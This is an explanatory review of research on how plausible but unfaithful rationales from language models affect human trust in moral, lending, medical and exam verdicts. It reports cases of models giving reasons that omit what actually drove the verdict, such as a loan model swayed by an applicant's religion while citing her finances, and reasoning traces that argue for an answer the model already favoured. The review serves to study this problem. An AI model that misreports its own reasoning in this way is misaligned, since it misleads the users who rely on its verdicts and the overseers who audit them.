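# How plausible but unfaithful rationales affect trust in AI moral and policy verdicts

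## What an unfaithful rationale is and how reliance on AI is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually answer a question with both a verdict (the answer or recommendation) and a rationale (the reasons for it, in ordinary language). The question might be whether to report a colleague, or whether an applicant qualifies for a housing grant. The rationale reads like an account of how the model reached the verdict, but it may not be one. Training teaches a model to produce fluent reasons, but does not guarantee that those reasons played any part in the verdict. In experiments using questions with a checkable answer, a rationale usually makes people accept more of the model's right answers and more of its wrong ones. On moral questions, experiments have produced conflicting results about whether a rationale has any effect beyond that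 of the recommendation alone.

A dilemma about a self-driving car shows how a rationale can mislead. The car's brakes fail. If it continues ahead, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills the man, the woman and the boy inside. Suppose a model is given the options in that order and picks "continue ahead" on grounds of fairness, arguing that the passengers should not die because the pedestrians broke the law. When the swerve is listed first, the model picks the swerve, also on grounds of fairness, arguing that the passengers chose to ride in the car and people in the street should not die because it failed. Either answer is reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that the listing order changed the verdict, and neither rationale mentions it.

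The two rationales are illustrative, but models do flip their answers in this way. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave several models this dilemma and thousands like it, asked for one-word answers, and then swapped the contents of the two cases. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in 19 percent of the dilemmas, the smaller Llama 3 8B in 43 percent, and Mistral 7B in 78 percent. A model that ignored the content and always chose the case in the same position would change its choice every time, and Mistral 7B was not far from doing that. These models are now old, and a single flip is weak evidence because models choose words with some randomness and can give different answers to an identical prompt. A convincing test has to show more flips than repeating the same prompt would produce.

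### Right, plausible and faithful

The car case involves three properties that people often confuse. A verdict is right when it matches the correct answer, if there is one. A rationale is plausible when a reader finds it convincing, and faithful when it reports what produced the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses the last two terms in much this way and adds that plausibility depends on the reader. For example, an explanation full of medical terms may convince a patient while a doctor spots the flaw in it.

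The two verdicts about the car cannot both be right, yet both rationales are plausible, and both omit the deciding factor. Fairness may still have played some part each time, so faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. A rationale can be less than fully faithful because of what it omits, even if every sentence in it is true.

A verdict's correctness and its rationale's plausibility and faithfulness can occur in any combination. Suppose a model that screens loan applications rejects an applicant because of her surname, but its rationale cites her debts. If she really cannot afford the loan, the verdict is right and the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the model then misreads another applicant's income of 4,800 as 480 and rejects him, citing his low income. That verdict is wrong, but the rationale is faithful because the misread income did cause the rejection, and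 it will look plausible to anyone who has not seen the file. The model might also correctly approve a third application because its wording resembles that of borrowers who repaid. If the rationale gives this reason, it is faithful, but many loan officers would find it absurd.

Experiments also show that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a task in which a model must edit its input so that its own decision would change. The explanation is faithful if the edit does change the decision. Larger models did better at this. But one style of prompt, which guided the model with rationales, made the edits more plausible and less faithful: they were smaller and closer to the evidence humans would point to, but they changed the decision less often.

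### Why stated reasons can be unfaithful

Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a model's explanation is faithful. The first is that a model writes its explanation by the same process that wrote its answer, without access to any record of how it reached that answer. In a post-hoc explanation, the model has already stated its verdict and continues the text by supporting it. A reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, can influence the answer, but the model may already lean towards one answer before the trace begins. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports traces from leading models that seem to argue for an answer towards which the model was already biased. The paper also considers another explanation, that a new wording makes the model recall different facts, and finds that several lines of evidence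 count against it.

The second reason is that asking a model to explain its decision can change that decision. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this by having four models judge who was to blame in everyday quarrels. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict instead of after, 22.8 percent of verdicts changed on identical stories, compared with roughly 8 percent when they were asked the same question again.

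Bias and flattery are the third reason. Training rewards replies that people like, and people like a coherent justification whether or not it is accurate. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that this is why models discuss morality in such lofty terms. They collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models and had other models sort the reasons by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment up to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 percent of the answers, compared with about 20 percent for typical human adults, and the average stage barely changed from one dilemma to the next. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted them poorly, though reasons and choices broadly matched across the whole set. A person with firm principles would also score high on every dilemma,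 so the uniformity alone does not prove that the reasons had no part in the choices. It does mean that a model's appeal to principle carries little information about the particular case.

### Moral and administrative verdicts that turn on unmentioned features

The closest real counterpart to the car example comes from lending. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built pairs of inputs that differ in one attribute, counted how often a model's yes-or-no decision flipped in each direction, and checked whether the stated reasoning cited the attribute as a reason. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 played a loan officer, and adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed its decision. The finances were the same, but the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one rationale and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it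 in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

This design tests faithfulness more directly than a flip alone does, because it checks what the reasoning contains. The effects are small, though, with the hidden attributes shifting acceptance by 1.5 to 6 points across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions). Rewriting an application to change one attribute may also change something else. Filtering reduced this risk but could not remove it.

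The shifts are larger on actual moral dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 accounts of quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits flipped 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts, no more than ordinarily change between runs on the same text. Retelling the same story from another narrative point of view flipped 24.3 percent, and the explanations then used slightly more words like "clearly" and fewer like "perhaps". Some of these flips are arguably reasonable, because a change of narrator may hint at something about the situation.

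It is harder to say that about the order of considerations. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user gave one consideration for an action and one against. In four frontier models, swapping their order reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases. The average shift was significant only when the considerations arrived in separate messages, where the later one weighed more. So newer models do better than the car experiment would suggest when both considerations are in the same message.

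A user who tries the options in both orders can still miss a bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran twenty dilemmas on ten frontier models and separated the effect of an option's position, the effect of the word "yes" and a preference for the affirmative verdict itself. Every configuration showed at least one of these biases. Some of the newest models were almost unaffected by position or wording but markedly preferred the affirmative verdict, a preference that swapping the options cannot reveal.

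Firm verdicts are not evidence of sound judgment either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method that cut a model's hedged advice from 25.5 to 6.2 percent on a test of personal dilemmas. However, the rate at which the model sided with whichever party told the story stayed at about 45 percent.

### Measuring reliance where there is a right answer

Reliance means acting on an AI's verdict or adopting it. Accepting a wrong verdict is overreliance. Where an experimenter knows the right answers, two rates describe what people do:

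$$A_R = \frac{\text{right verdicts accepted}}{\text{all right verdicts}} \qquad A_W = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts accepted}}{\text{all wrong verdicts}}$$

The second is the rate of overreliance. The difference between them is discrimination, $D = A_R - A_W$. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, and also for someone who tosses a coin. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, add a measure that starts from the accepted verdicts and asks how many of them were bad:

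$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts accepted}}{\text{all verdicts accepted}}$$

In an invented example, a model gives 100 verdicts, 70 right and 30 wrong. One group of people sees the verdicts without rationales, and a second group sees them with rationales.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 70) | 42 (60%) | 56 (80%) |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 30) | 12 (40%) | 18 (60%) |
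| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| False trust | 12 of 54 (22%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| Correct decisions in total | 60 | 68 |

The rationale raised acceptance of right and wrong verdicts alike by 20 points, so it did not help people tell them apart. People still made eight more correct decisions, but only because the model was right more often than wrong. With 30 right verdicts and 70 wrong ones, the same rationale would cut correct decisions from 60 to 52. An experiment that reports only total accuracy can therefore make a merely persuasive rationale look helpful or harmful, depending on how many wrong verdicts the experimenter included.

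False trust has to be read together with the other rates, because it can fall while overreliance rises if acceptance of right verdicts rises faster. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues with 25 people in each condition, false trust was 43.9 percent with a post-hoc explanation instead of 47.3, but people accepted 58.0 percent of the wrong answers instead of 54.2. Someone who rejects nearly every verdict can also have very low false trust and still be of no use as a judge.

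Questionnaires ask people whether they trust an AI or found its explanation helpful, but their answers can differ from how much they rely on it when making decisions. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83 percent of the post-hoc explanations, which a second model had written to defend the AI's answers, and for 56.5 percent of the AI's own reasoning traces. When they called a trace helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent judged correctly when they called the trace unhelpful.

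### Moral questions without an agreed answer

Each of these measures requires a known correct answer, which nobody has for the car with failed brakes or for most questions on which people want moral advice. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas about which reasonable people could disagree, so they scored models on consistency rather than correctness.

One way around the problem is to use annotators' judgments as the answer key. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people scrutinise moral reasoning written by AI, classifies verdicts as correct or incorrect using the labels of an existing benchmark, but warns that these labels reflect annotator consensus rather than moral truth. "Discrimination" then measures agreement with the annotators, and a participant who rejects a "correct" verdict may have made no mistake. This approach is reasonable for cases on which almost everyone agrees,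 such as gratuitous cruelty, but becomes less so as the questions get harder. The study also found that trust was more closely associated with endorsing the verdict than with detecting errors in the reasoning, so a trust rating on a moral question may largely reflect whether the reader already agreed.

Experiments on contested questions therefore use the advice effect. The experimenter assigns people at random to advice for an option or advice against it, and compares how many in each group support the option:

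$$\text{Advice effect} = P(\text{support} \mid \text{advised for}) - P(\text{support} \mid \text{advised against})$$

Suppose 62 percent of people support letting the car swerve when the AI advises it, and 41 percent do when the AI advises against it. The advice effect is 21 points. If two more groups read the same advice with reasons attached, and support is 70 percent in one and 35 percent in the other, the effect is 35 points and the reasons have added 14. If support is 62 and 41 percent again, the reasons have added nothing. Because people were randomly assigned to the groups, differences in their prior opinions should cancel out.

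People persuaded by a good argument and people who simply went along with the machine count equally toward the advice effect, so it doesn't measure error. Whether going along is a mistake is a separate question about moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. The advice effect does estimate how much an arbitrary feature of the prompt can change users' judgments. Suppose a model recommends whichever option comes first, and users list the options in no particular order. The order then effectively assigns the advice at random, as in an experiment. With an advice effect of 21 points, support for swerving will differ by 21 points between users who listed swerving first and users who listed it second.

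## How adding a rationale changes acceptance of right and wrong answers

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 people judge reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not those answers were correct. For the reviews, the explanations were only highlighted words. Researchers have since run the same comparison with fluent rationales written by language models. These have usually raised acceptance of right answers, but their effect on wrong answers has varied much more.

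### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow a rationale but could not check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam of the Indian Institutes of Technology. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full reasoning traces are visible. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

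There were five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a post-hoc explanation defending the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Palod and colleagues report the share of answers that each group judged correct (J) and false trust (F), the share of those that were wrong. Because exactly half of the answers were wrong, both acceptance rates follow from these two numbers:

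$$A_R = 2J(1-F) \qquad A_W = 2JF$$

For example, when people saw only the answer, J was 0.573 and F was 0.473, so they accepted 2 × 0.573 × 0.473 = 54.2 percent of the wrong answers.

| What people saw with the answer | Judged correct (J) | False trust (F) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
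| Post-hoc explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The paper's separate precision and recall figures imply nearly the same rates for the post-hoc explanation, with acceptance rising from 61 to 75 percent for right answers and from 53 to 58 percent for wrong ones.

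The post-hoc explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative". The explanation was persuasive, but one that carried no information would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. The phrase fits the reasoning trace even less well, because the trace raised acceptance only of right answers. False trust was highest when people saw no rationale. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so nearly half of the answers they accepted were wrong.

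The sample is also too small to show that the rationales were informative. Each condition has only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if the judgments were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 13 points for right answers, 14 for wrong answers and 19 for discrimination. Right answers were accepted more often with a post-hoc explanation, but by barely more than the margin of error, and the explanation's effects on wrong answers and on discrimination were well within their margins. Each person made several judgments, so the true margins are probably wider. The main text reports no significance tests.

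A muddled trace may work as a warning, which could explain how traces help people who cannot solve the problem. Participants accepted only 35.6 percent of the answers whose trace they had called unhelpful. The published rates imply that about 56 percent of those answers were wrong, compared with about 45 percent of the answers whose trace they had called helpful. That difference is a weak signal, but it can still help people who have no other way to judge an answer.

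The arguments for and against had a different effect from the post-hoc explanation. People accepted 57.3 percent of answers, the same as with no rationale, but more of the accepted answers were right. They also accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only condition in which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but their own figures show that the summary did both too. People who saw the trace were also as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as those who saw the arguments for and against. With 25 people per condition, the study was too small to establish which format was best.

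### Predictions about strangers and used cars

A larger experiment varied how hard the rationale tried to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone in an old census earned above a certain income. GPT-4o's predictions were right for roughly two-thirds of the students and three-quarters of the census profiles. Some participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, the last of which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Everyone judged 20 profiles and learned after each one whether their choice was correct.

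Marusich and colleagues found the clearest rise in reliance with the neutral explanation, although they had predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. The persuasive explanation's effect on reliance fell just short of significance. Reliance tapered off with the extreme explanation, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups.

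It may seem odd that people could follow a mostly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. When a person chooses between two options and the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, the change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = q\,\Delta A_R-(1-q)\,\Delta A_W$$

If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, a rise of five points in both acceptance rates adds only two points to accuracy. A difference of that size is hard to detect with 80 people per type of explanation. If acceptance of wrong predictions rises more than acceptance of right ones, the gain shrinks further. When Marusich and colleagues split the data, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. They had not planned the split, so the result is only suggestive.

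*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 240 people that measured acceptance of right and wrong advice more precisely. Participants with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars decided whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1's advice was right for 75 percent of the cars, according to three automotive experts. Half the participants also saw an explanation with the advice. The explanation significantly raised acceptance of right advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0 to 62.3 percent, which was not a significant change.

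The rises in acceptance of right and wrong advice did not differ significantly, so the data are consistent with the explanation making people more likely to agree in general, and do not establish that it affected only right advice. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, almost exactly what the formula gives (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3). Mishra and colleagues count this gain as support for their hypothesis that explanations improve "appropriate reliance", which they measure by accuracy, but they too warn that it does not show that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

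Mishra and colleagues also tested a kind of support that gave no reasons. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts from the AI, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice by about five points and of wrong advice by about six, but only when the two extra verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the extra verdicts agreed. People evidently took agreement as confirmation anyway. A written explanation may work partly the same way, as a sign of support that people count in the verdict's favor without examining it.

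### Skin lesions: lay people and physicians

The clearest evidence that a rationale can increase overreliance comes from medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) asked 623 lay people whether moles in photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 images, with and without AI help, and the AI diagnosed 10 of them correctly. Some people saw only the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image, similar images, or a text explanation.

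An image classifier diagnosed the mole. GPT-4V, a separate model that can process images, then received the diagnosis and wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V could describe the mole's visible features but could not report what had led the classifier to its verdict, so the explanations were post hoc and nothing in the process ensured that they were faithful.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | Diagnosis and confidence only | With text explanation |
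|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Across all 12 images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two changes for the text explanation in the published version, and the same 14.6-point drop for the bare diagnosis when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, any accuracy lost when the AI was wrong meant an equal rise in agreement with its error. Compared with the diagnosis alone, the text added 4.8 points to acceptance of right diagnoses and 6.5 points to acceptance of wrong ones, so discrimination between right and wrong diagnoses fell slightly.

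Overall accuracy still improved most with the text explanation, because the AI was right on about five of every six images. The extra gain from right diagnoses and the extra loss from wrong ones balance when 4.8*q* = 6.5(1 − *q*), which is when the AI is right about 58 percent of the time. Below that, lay people would do better with the bare diagnosis, assuming they reacted to each right or wrong diagnosis in the same way.

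Some of the misleading explanations were not obviously false. In one case, the classifier labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that its two halves differed in shape. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and lay readers have little idea how much of it is normal. Dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor text still influenced people more than poor heat maps or poorly matched images did.

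Physicians seemed much harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a more difficult task, naming the skin condition in a photograph. The bare diagnosis raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the text explanation by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. Wrong diagnoses hardly affected their accuracy in any format. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's account of the contrast: a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

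That account is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Without AI help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5 percent of cases, so there were very few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from the task by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. A larger share of students than physicians met this definition. But someone who cannot diagnose skin conditions will also miss every case that the AI gets wrong, so the label does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. The physicians' resistance also depended on when they saw the AI's output. In the text group, the share of deferential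 physicians was 19 points higher when they saw the output before forming their own view than when they made a diagnosis first.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of expertise because it directly measured how often radiologists' diagnoses matched the AI's. The 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. Some saw GPT-4's standard output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and others saw step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning did not noticeably change overreliance, since when both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the AI in 30.6 percent of cases with the standard output and 30.4 percent with the reasoning.

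Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to assess the AI's output, but part of it may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave the standard output. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were still more accurate in a regression that adjusted for this difference. An analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format found no significant benefit, but it left out the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

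### A task on which reasons exposed errors

Only one of these experiments found a rationale that clearly helped people catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The study measured error recovery, or how often people rejected a wrong AI answer and found the correct one themselves. This is stricter than measuring how often they rejected a wrong answer, because they could reject it and still choose another wrong option.

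| LSAT questions | Answer alone | Answer with ChatGPT-5's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right AI answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Recovered from wrong AI answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

With the explanation, the students outperformed the AI, which was right on 60 percent of the questions. Error recovery would have fallen if the explanation had only made them more likely to agree with the AI. Explanations by human experts helped less, and students who saw them were right on 55.5 percent of the questions overall.

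The same team found nothing similar on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In an experiment with 100 students, the AI's answer alone greatly improved accuracy, and adding an explanation brought no significant further gain. Error recovery with the written explanation was 16.2 percent, the lowest of the four kinds of AI help, although the differences between them were not significant. In a smaller study, 27 students gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 percent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

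Cohen and colleagues suggest that LSAT questions suit written explanations because the question and explanation are both verbal arguments. A reader can check whether the question contains the premise the explanation states and whether the conclusion follows. With a visual puzzle, the reader must first translate the words into shapes. However, the models, explanations and tasks all differed between the experiments, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The LSAT result also rests on 20 people per condition and only four wrong answers, whose explanations may have had unusually visible flaws.

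### How far difficulty and knowledge explain the differences

Three of the experiments give enough detail to compare the changes in both acceptance rates directly.

| Effect of adding the rationale | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation, exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | +13.6 points | +3.8 points | +9.8 points |
| Reasoning trace, exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | +14.6 points | −0.2 points | +14.8 points |
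| Explanation, used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | +4.7 points | +2.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Text explanation, moles, lay people (Xu and colleagues) | +4.8 points | +6.5 points | −1.7 points |

With a rationale, people accepted more right answers in every row, and the LSAT experiment suggests the same. The common claim that rationales raise acceptance "regardless of correctness" is roughly right for the cars and the moles. Kim and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, also found that people relied more on both correct and incorrect answers. But the results vary, and the rationales for the exam problems and LSAT questions may have contained useful information.

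Task difficulty does not account for this variation. The exam problems were too hard for most participants, but the estimated gain in discrimination was large. The rationale did the most harm on the mole task, which was much easier, since lay people got 69.7 percent right without help. The LSAT questions were not easy, since people who saw only the AI's answer got fewer than half of them right, which was worse than any group with AI help did on the visual puzzles.

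The reader's own knowledge matters more. It clearly affects how much people rely on an AI in the first place, but it does not always stop them from following wrong answers. In the small puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students whose first answer conflicted with the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9 percent when it was highest. Among the lay people judging moles, those whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential had been less accurate than the others before seeing the AI's advice (65.8 percent compared with 72.5 percent). The radiologists followed fewer than a third of the wrong diagnoses when they saw GPT-4's standard output or its step-by-step reasoning. But Spitzer and colleagues showed another group of radiologists a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis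 was wrong, they still followed it 63 percent of the time if the explanation was correct and 80 percent if it was not.

Knowledge is a poorer guide to what the rationale adds. Palod and colleagues asked participants, before each answer, whether they knew how to solve the problem, and the share of correct judgments depended heavily on the reply:

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer alone | Post-hoc explanation | Reasoning trace |
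|---|---|---|---|
| "I know it" | 80.0% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it, given time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Does not know how to solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 58.9% |

Rationales helped only the people who could not solve the problem quickly or at all, and may have harmed those who knew the answer. These subgroups are even smaller than the original conditions, so the individual figures are unreliable, but the pattern does not suggest that rationales always harm people who don't know the answer.

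A narrower kind of knowledge, the ability to check the stated reasons, fits the results better. A high-school graduate who cannot solve a physics problem may still notice a step that does not follow. Readers of a law-school question can test the argument against the text in the question. A lay person told that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border but cannot judge whether it is irregular enough to matter. In the income and exam predictions, even a sensible reason, such as few absences from school, cannot settle whether a particular student passed.

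In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people vetted AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Some worked from the full source document, some from passages retrieved by a search tool, and some from a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. The retrieved passages let people work faster than the full document did, with comparable quality. The explanations were also quick to use, but they gave people another judgment about the evidence instead of the evidence itself. People relied on them too much and became less accurate, and long answers seemed to make the problem worse.

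Even an argument that readers can check does not reliably help them. Bansal and colleagues also tested people on LSAT questions, and found that adding written explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence.

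## Whether readers can tell a faithful rationale from an unfaithful one

Suppose two banks use different models to screen loan applications, and both models reject the same applicant with the sentence "Her debts are too high for her income." At the first bank, her debts caused the rejection. At the second, her surname did, and the model would have approved someone with the same debts and a different name. Only the first bank's rationale is faithful. A loan officer who checks the decision reads the same words at either bank, so the two rationales must have the same effect on him.

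Readers can therefore respond differently to unfaithful rationales only if those rationales tend to use different words. For a given verdict on a given case, and readers who have nothing but the text to go on, the difference in acceptance is:

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{unfaithful})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{faithful})=\sum_t P(\text{accept}\mid t)\,\big[P(t\mid\text{unfaithful})-P(t\mid\text{faithful})\big]$$

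Here *t* runs over all the texts a model might write. If each text is equally common among faithful and unfaithful rationales, the bracket is always zero, so the difference is zero too. If unfaithful rationales contradict themselves more often and readers notice contradictions, readers will accept unfaithful rationales less often. But they will be just as likely to reject a faithful rationale that contains the same contradiction.

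Comparing several cases can reveal more than reading a single rationale. The two conflicting loan rationales that Arcuschin and colleagues obtained from Claude Sonnet 4 each look reasonable alone. The problem appears only when someone reads both, and an applicant normally sees just one decision.

Even a person who sees every decision may not find the real cause. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved this with a minimal example. A model decides by a forbidden feature *f*, while the explanation cites a permitted feature *p*, and the two features always have the same value:

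$$\text{model: yes if } f\ge 0 \qquad\quad \text{explanation: yes if } p\ge 0 \qquad\quad f=p \text{ in every case}$$

The explanation predicts every decision correctly but gives the wrong cause. More real cases would never reveal the error. Someone would have to construct a case in which *f* and *p* differ, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did when they changed one sentence about an applicant's religion. Real features rarely match perfectly, but a postcode can correlate with race closely enough to create the same problem.

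### Signs of unfaithfulness in the text

The wording of a rationale might still hint at whether it is faithful. *Critical or Compliant?* tested which flaws readers notice. The researchers left some pieces of AI reasoning about moral scenarios intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. Each of 800 people then read one piece and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
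|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Unfaithful rationales often leave out what really mattered. The most similar error planted in *Critical or Compliant?* was a missing step, which readers overlooked about 60 percent of the time even though the question told them to look for errors. A hidden cause is probably harder still to notice, because removing a premise leaves a gap in the argument, whereas "her debts are too high" is a complete argument without any mention of the surname. The odds that a reader reported an error were also nearly 40 percent lower when the reasoning sounded confident instead of neutral.

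Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could identify which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning trace had influenced a later one. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, choosing the influential sentence from four candidates each time. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, and nobody got half of the questions right. The most popular answer was correct on only 40 percent of questions. People who took longer did no better, and neither did people with a scientific or technical background.

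People's accuracy differed greatly between the two models, which the average doesn't show. Their intuitions about which sentence led to which helped somewhat with DeepSeek-R1, where they answered 37.8 percent of the questions correctly, but misled them about Qwen3-32B, where they got 20.9 percent right, which is worse than guessing.

Levy and colleagues asked people to identify which earlier sentence in a trace influenced a later one, which is harder than judging whether a rationale is faithful. In one question, about a runner who does 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the distance. When the "Hmm" sentence was deleted, the model started its next sentence on a different point. A reader could easily miss that influence and still understand why the model gave its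 final answer. Deleting a sentence also fails to reveal its influence when the same fact appears elsewhere, as the distance did in the problem itself. The study therefore showed that people cannot reconstruct a trace sentence by sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot tell whether the main stated reason produced the verdict.

AI judges do somewhat better than chance at a similar task, picking out the steps in a written solution that influenced its final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their mathematical reasoning and counted how often they reached the same final answer. One solution contained two almost identical steps that raised the possibility of a mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent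 because the model had found a wrong sign. Capable AI judges identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the best score that measurement noise would allow. Training a judge for the task improved its performance a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on those with right ones. The text evidently contains some information about which steps mattered, but even a trained judge recovers only part of it.

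### What the experiments on misleading explanations varied

Researchers use "misleading explanation" to mean one that misreports how the AI reached its answer, one that argues for a wrong answer, or one that defends a prediction made at random. Only the first meaning concerns faithfulness.

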